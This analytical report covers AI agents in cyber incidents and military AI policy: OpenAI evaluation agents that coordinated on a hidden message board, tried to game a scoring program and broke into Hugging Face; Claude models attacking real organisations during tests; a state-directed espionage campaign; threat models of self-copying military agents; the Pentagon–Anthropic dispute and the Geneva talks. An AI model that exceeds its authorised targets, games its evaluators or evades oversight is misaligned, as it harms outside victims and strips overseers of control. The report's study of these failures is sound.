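OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks are probably impossible.

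On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the others and asked for help. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

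On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied private data and four private code repositories. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure afterwards.

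### Why the agents attacked

The main evidence of the agents' motives is the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Many had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 were interested in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check that the agents feared, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

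The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no authority to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. On another occasion, an agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative, even though the group was already breaking into the company's systems. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

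These findings about motives are less certain than the record of what the agents did. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries, which agents had made while testing ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, but the investigators said they had noted any important removal.

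### How OpenAI found out

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team had noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the problem did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

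Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own agents' activity only after an alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained control of some of its research computers. On 20 July it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

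No humans initiated the attack, but before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, assumed that people were behind it. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that his company had caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". The owners of a government network attacked during a crisis might make the same reasonable assumption and blame a hostile state.

### Anthropic's four incidents

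OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

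| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
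| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it realised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The models had said they believed they were in a simulation, but by September Anthropic no longer accepted this as a full explanation. It concluded that they had dismissed evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck,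 because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, each Claude model worked alone. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the models' actions and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But the incidents were harder to notice, perhaps because they were smaller. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January.

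Opus 4.7's error resembles the familiar military mistake of attacking the wrong place because of a misleading record. An officer could reduce that risk by giving an agent an exact list of permitted targets, which Anthropic's tests did not include. A list would have helped less with OpenAI's agents, since many of them already understood that Hugging Face was off limits.

### An attack that people directed

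A 2025 espionage campaign shows that AI can do most of the work of an attack while people keep control of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as examining networks and sorting stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from examining a network to attacking it. They also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its findings.

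The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and security specialists doubted it, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even if it is right, it measures how much work people did, not how much control they had. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the people in the espionage campaign as "in the loop".

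That control could weaken as campaigns grow. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If four hours of work needs ten minutes of review, one person could oversee about 25 attacks at once. With hundreds, the operator would have too little attention for each one, like someone supervising 100 drones.

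The operators' control did not protect the victims, whom a state-backed group had attacked with a commercial product. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to map its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

### What armed forces want from agents

Armed forces already break into enemy networks to spy on them or disable equipment, and agents could let them attack many more at once. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the US government promises to adopt agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. US Cyber Command received its first dedicated funding for AI in 2026, and its chief AI officer is to use the technology in attack as well as defence, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Just Security article also says the administration may let private firms run AI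 cyber operations for the government, which would put another organisation between a commander and the agents.

The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* sets 2033 as the target for "semi-autonomous" digital agents. In August 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that people were still responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks themselves. But an AI agent used as a cyber weapon could avoid the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, because the 2023 Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons.

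### Could a software weapon outlast its operators?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that these agents could be far harder to stop than drones because software needs neither fuel nor repairs. A drone that escapes control soon runs out of battery or ammunition, so the damage resembles that of an industrial accident.

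They argue that governments want the ability to cut off another country's power, water or fuel because it gives them leverage over that country. A small state might also want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates even if an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Competition would push states to field these agents before testing them properly. If an agent escaped, it could copy itself onto computers around the world or split itself into parts that run on many machines, and its operators would have to find every copy.

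The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support some steps of this argument, but not the ones that would make such a weapon hard to stop.

| Step | Did it happen in these incidents? |
|---|---|
| AI carries out a long attack without human direction | Yes, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Agents attack a target nobody assigned | Yes, with models from both companies |
| Agents spread through the victim's network | Yes, at Hugging Face |
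| A model copies itself onto outside computers | Neither company reported this |
| Copies keep running after the operator shuts down the original | No |
| The attack cuts off power, water or fuel | No |

The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, but the models themselves remained on OpenAI's computers. The agents also depended on limited budgets of computing time. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Some outside process had probably ended their runs, and the attack faded soon afterwards.

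This is only weak evidence that the agents could not have copied themselves. They had little reason to try, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of copies. Anthropic reported that Claude did not try to copy itself out in the three incidents it described in July, but those models also had a narrow task that did not require copying. A military agent with orders to survive would have a much stronger reason to copy itself.

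Agents left behind material that outlasted them. After OpenAI's repairs erased the earlier message board in July, agents built another within about two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code from earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. Shutting down every agent is therefore not enough if later agents can find what earlier ones left behind.

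Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile, arguing that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt. Others object that defenders would notice the agents' large files moving, but thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time. Dubber and Lazar also doubt that a ban would work, because governments can't show inspectors the software flaws they keep secret without making those flaws useless.

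The comparison with WannaCry shows that software can spread far beyond its original targets without advanced AI, but each of those programs was only a few hundred kilobytes. A leading AI model is far larger and needs powerful chips to run. Dubber and Lazar accept that running one across scattered computers would be slow, and describe this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state might solve within a few years. They may be right, but these incidents do not test that prediction.

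### Were these just badly run tests?

*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that the attack should worry people for different reasons from those OpenAI gave. There is a good case for blaming the way OpenAI ran its tests, because the isolation failed, some tasks had no solution, and OpenAI had not switched on monitoring it already used elsewhere. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses in its public products.

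Those results suggest that ordinary users face much less risk, but they are less reassuring about military use. An agent built to attack foreign networks needs access to them, so its operator cannot isolate it. The operator would also have to remove safeguards that block hacking. A faulty set-up does not explain every case, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

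The attacks ended without lasting disaster, but OpenAI did not end the one on Hugging Face by recognising it and ordering a halt. It finished shutting down work on that family of models only at the end of July, after finding one more version still running on the 29th.

OpenAI then paused some training, strengthened the isolation of its tests and now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to spread. Anthropic added tests and live monitoring, and set stricter rules for outside partners.

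Newer Claude models also behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do to a real company. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would still have missed the original incident.

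### What a military could infer

A commander could reasonably conclude that ordering an agent not to attack something does not physically prevent it from doing so. Target lists and warnings need to be backed by limits the agent cannot change, such as restricted access and a separate system that can cut it off. The espionage campaign also suggests that people can approve the important steps without doing most of the work, if they have time to check the results.

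The incidents do not show how often a military agent would exceed its orders. The 1,200 agents on the message board were only 6% of the total even if OpenAI launched as few as 20,000, and they were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved. But once agents could see others attacking, nearly all of them joined in, so a commander can't safely assume that agents will fail independently. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around their orders. About ten would be expected to do so on their own, but all 10,000 could if those ten can recruit the rest.

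OpenAI lost control over the attack on Hugging Face because its agents chose the target themselves and the company did not know what they were doing. A government whose agents did this to another country would also lose some control over its use of force, since it could end up in a conflict it had not chosen. Company records and outside investigators provide strong evidence of the attack, but the agents' motives are less certain. In the espionage campaign, a company failed to control access to a powerful tool, which the attackers obtained against its wishes. These incidents do not show that an AI weapon can survive after its operators switch it off.

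## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and two courts have since reached different results on whether the Pentagon acted legally. Few people would question Anthropic's right to ban the accounts of the Chinese group that misused Claude for espionage, but it is less clear whether a company should be able to refuse lawful uses to its own government.

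### From a contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes these facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

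In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to several AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

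Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he was more worried about the law, which lawmakers had written before AI made it possible to monitor so many people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger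 to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

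Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon did not act as though it suspected Anthropic of such ties. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

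### What the Pentagon said it feared

In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's case, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited two events. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

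If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, he had good reason to worry. Patriot crews could not defend against ballistic missiles once they had to wait for the Air Force's approval, and a phone call to a company could take even longer. But the Pentagon would have had to call only about the uses that Anthropic had excluded, and Anthropic could not have stopped it from skipping the call.

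The claim about disabling Claude was weaker. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on military systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test that version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

By August the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had secret access. At a hearing in July, its lawyers argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

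This argument is stronger, because tests do not always reveal how a model will behave in use. But it applies equally to every other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude partly with models from OpenAI, whose AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The only remaining question was whether the government could trust a company that openly objected to some uses not to secretly train a future model to resist them.

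### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin heard the challenge to the label imposed under Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review labels under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend Anthropic's label under that law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

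| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk under the law? | The risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that any person will manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes, because the law concerns covert attacks | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
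| Did it matter that Anthropic got no advance notice? | Yes, this violated its right to due process | No, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Lin found that a company which openly insists on certain contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The majority in Washington held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Bot Mutiny quotes. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, a new version might refuse a task that the military needs. They added that the Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

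Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That could happen, but a model can also fail because its training left it with too few constraints. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box". If nobody can predict what a model will do, there is reason to be cautious about letting it choose targets, as Anthropic argued.

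The courts also drew different conclusions about the government's motives. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The idea of a supply chain label came up only after the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had faced no penalty until it refused the contract term.

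These explanations may account for different measures against Anthropic. A contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But such a dispute does not explain why Hegseth barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The government admitted that no law gave him the power to impose that ban.

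Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She took the 2018 law's mention of manipulation alongside sabotage as a sign that Congress meant deliberate deception rather than "honest and upfront" limits on a product. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and receiving the label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

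On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

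On 20 November, with the full court still undecided on whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the label under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

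### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The other suppliers therefore probably accepted the clause.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the safety layer does. In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and retired senior military officers filed another.

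The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious reason to praise the replacements, and the article gives no test results.

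Michael also said that, even apart from the dispute, relying on one company's model had been a mistake because that company might fall behind. Several suppliers make it easier for the Pentagon to reject any one company's conditions. If four companies make suitable models and three accept all lawful uses, the fourth can delay a use it objects to only until the Pentagon replaces its model. Replacing Anthropic's took about six months for most classified work. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and other companies will remember that when they negotiate.

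### Who should be in control

The government is defending the authority of an elected president, rather than the unelected Amodei, to control the armed forces. If each supplier set its own limits, commanders would have to remember what every program allowed, and a company could influence a war by refusing to make an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

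This is a strong argument, and Anthropic accepts much of it. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Missile manufacturers do not choose targets, and most people would be alarmed if they did.

Anthropic is defending human control over the strike itself. An elected leader can order an attack on an enemy headquarters, but if the software picks the wrong building, the attack does not carry out the leader's decision. Suppose software chooses 1,000 targets and is wrong about 2% of them. Without human review, the military attacks 20 wrong targets. Reviewers who catch three in four mistakes reduce that to 5, while reviewers who catch one in ten reduce it only to 18.

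Anthropic's limit protects civilians only if people check the targets properly. The company was willing to let Claude support decisions that a person then approved, as in Maven, and its ban on autonomous warfare would not have stopped officers from approving targets in seconds.

The reliability argument also applies only until models become reliable enough. Amodei said autonomous weapons were beyond what Claude could do safely, but he did not call them wrong in every case. Someone must therefore decide when a model is good enough. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the operation and what would happen without the weapon. Similarly, an engine maker might warn an air force not to fly above a certain altitude. The air force would be foolish to ignore the warning, but most people would still want the air force to decide whether an emergency justified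 the risk.

The two sides seem to want similar outcomes. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

"Human involvement" could mean that an officer approves every target or only that an officer launches the weapon. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons that pass a review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own. A promise to stay within the law therefore puts few limits on how autonomous a weapon can be. Congress could set stricter limits by law.

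### Faster adoption and a draft law

Other US policy on military AI in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. In June Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct forces from several services, either in a region or for a particular function.

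A Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, set a tight schedule for the new command:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach an initial working capability |

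The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. A commander with that mission has a reason to prefer weapons that need fewer operators, although the memo does not specify how autonomous the weapons should be.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed some limits on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft's requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or shut it off, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

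The shut-off rule could be the most important, because it would bring American law closer to "meaningful human control", the standard that the US government has long rejected. But it would be hard to apply to drones like those in Ukraine, which need autonomy because jamming cuts off the operator. Congress would have to decide, for example, whether an automatic time limit counts as a shut-off or whether the operator must be able to intervene until the end.

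After a disputed strike, investigators could use the target records to check whether a person or the software had chosen the target, if the records survived and the Pentagon released them.

The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, so AI could still shape the options that a president considers.

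Despite these limits, the committee told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorsed its move towards lethal autonomous weapons. It also kept the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each attack. But it would make the Pentagon's internal review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The Trump administration has told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive behind that review, but officials could not rewrite a law.

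The rules have support in both parties. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. But committee approval is an early step, and both chambers must agree on a final text before it goes to the president. The 30 November memo still treated legislation for the new command as something Congress might not provide, which suggests that at least that part of the bill was unsettled.

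The draft rules give the job of testing the weapons to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which tries out weapons under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds while the new command adds more weapons to test. If Congress accepts the cut, the office might have to rely more on manufacturers' tests or let weapons into service with less testing.

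Competition is loosening the limits set by companies, while the draft law would tighten some of the government's. A law would have a clear advantage over a contract because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. It would also respect the principle Hegseth invoked against Anthropic, that elected officials should decide. The draft would settle less of the argument about surveillance, where it is less specific than several rival bills.

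So far, the dispute has weakened AI suppliers' control over access to their models, because a supplier that withholds a model for certain uses now risks far more than one contract. Court records are strong evidence of the commercial and legal pressure behind this change, but they do not show that any strike has escaped human control as a result. The Pentagon is no longer bound by Anthropic's conditions, but it still depends on private companies for models that its own lawyers say it can't fully evaluate.

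## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Congress can write rules only for American forces, and Anthropic could set conditions only on its own model. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

### A convention that any member can block

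The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which countries adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its weapons rules are in five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty.

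The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. Their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Each country chooses which protocols to join, so a new one would not bind a country that rejected it. That country may still want to block it, because others could use an agreed standard to criticise its weapons.

CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on them. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, when its task was to agree on the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

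### What the draft would ban and require

*Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 version of the draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can meet this definition and still be legal, as the Phalanx gun probably would be.

The draft bans autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. It also bans using any autonomous weapon when its effects can't be anticipated and limited as those laws require. Countries could not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully.

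Armies could use other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The people responsible should be able to foresee and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting what types of target it can attack, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it makes. The weapon should attack only military objects, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during use. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.

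That last choice is a large concession, because campaigners for meaningful human control want people to be able to stop a weapon, and this wording would allow a jammed drone that nobody can recall, as long as it disables itself. The draft also uses weaker language for the human control measures, which states "should" ensure, than for the bans.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. It therefore covers a drone that can choose its own targets, even if a pilot usually flies it. He distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon picks, and a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. Only a weapon limited to such a group could fall outside the definition.

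This helps with some difficult cases. A munition that waits for one chosen air-defence battery to switch on its radars would probably not be covered. That is closer to the Pentagon's view than to the ICRC's. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would be covered if it was choosing among types of object at a petrol station, as Ukrainian investigators believe.

### What disappeared before September

The group adopted its final text in the early hours of 5 September, after losing several of the stricter provisions.

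| Provision in earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Gone by July |
| Do not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Make weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Cut from the final text |
| Apply the rules to design and development | Cut from the final text |
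| Take account of ethical considerations | Cut from the final text |

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why the first provision mattered. A tank is always a military target, but a civilian bus is one only while it is carrying troops, so a weapon that attacks buses may strike after the soldiers have got off. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the July draft did not include one. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

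In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the final text.

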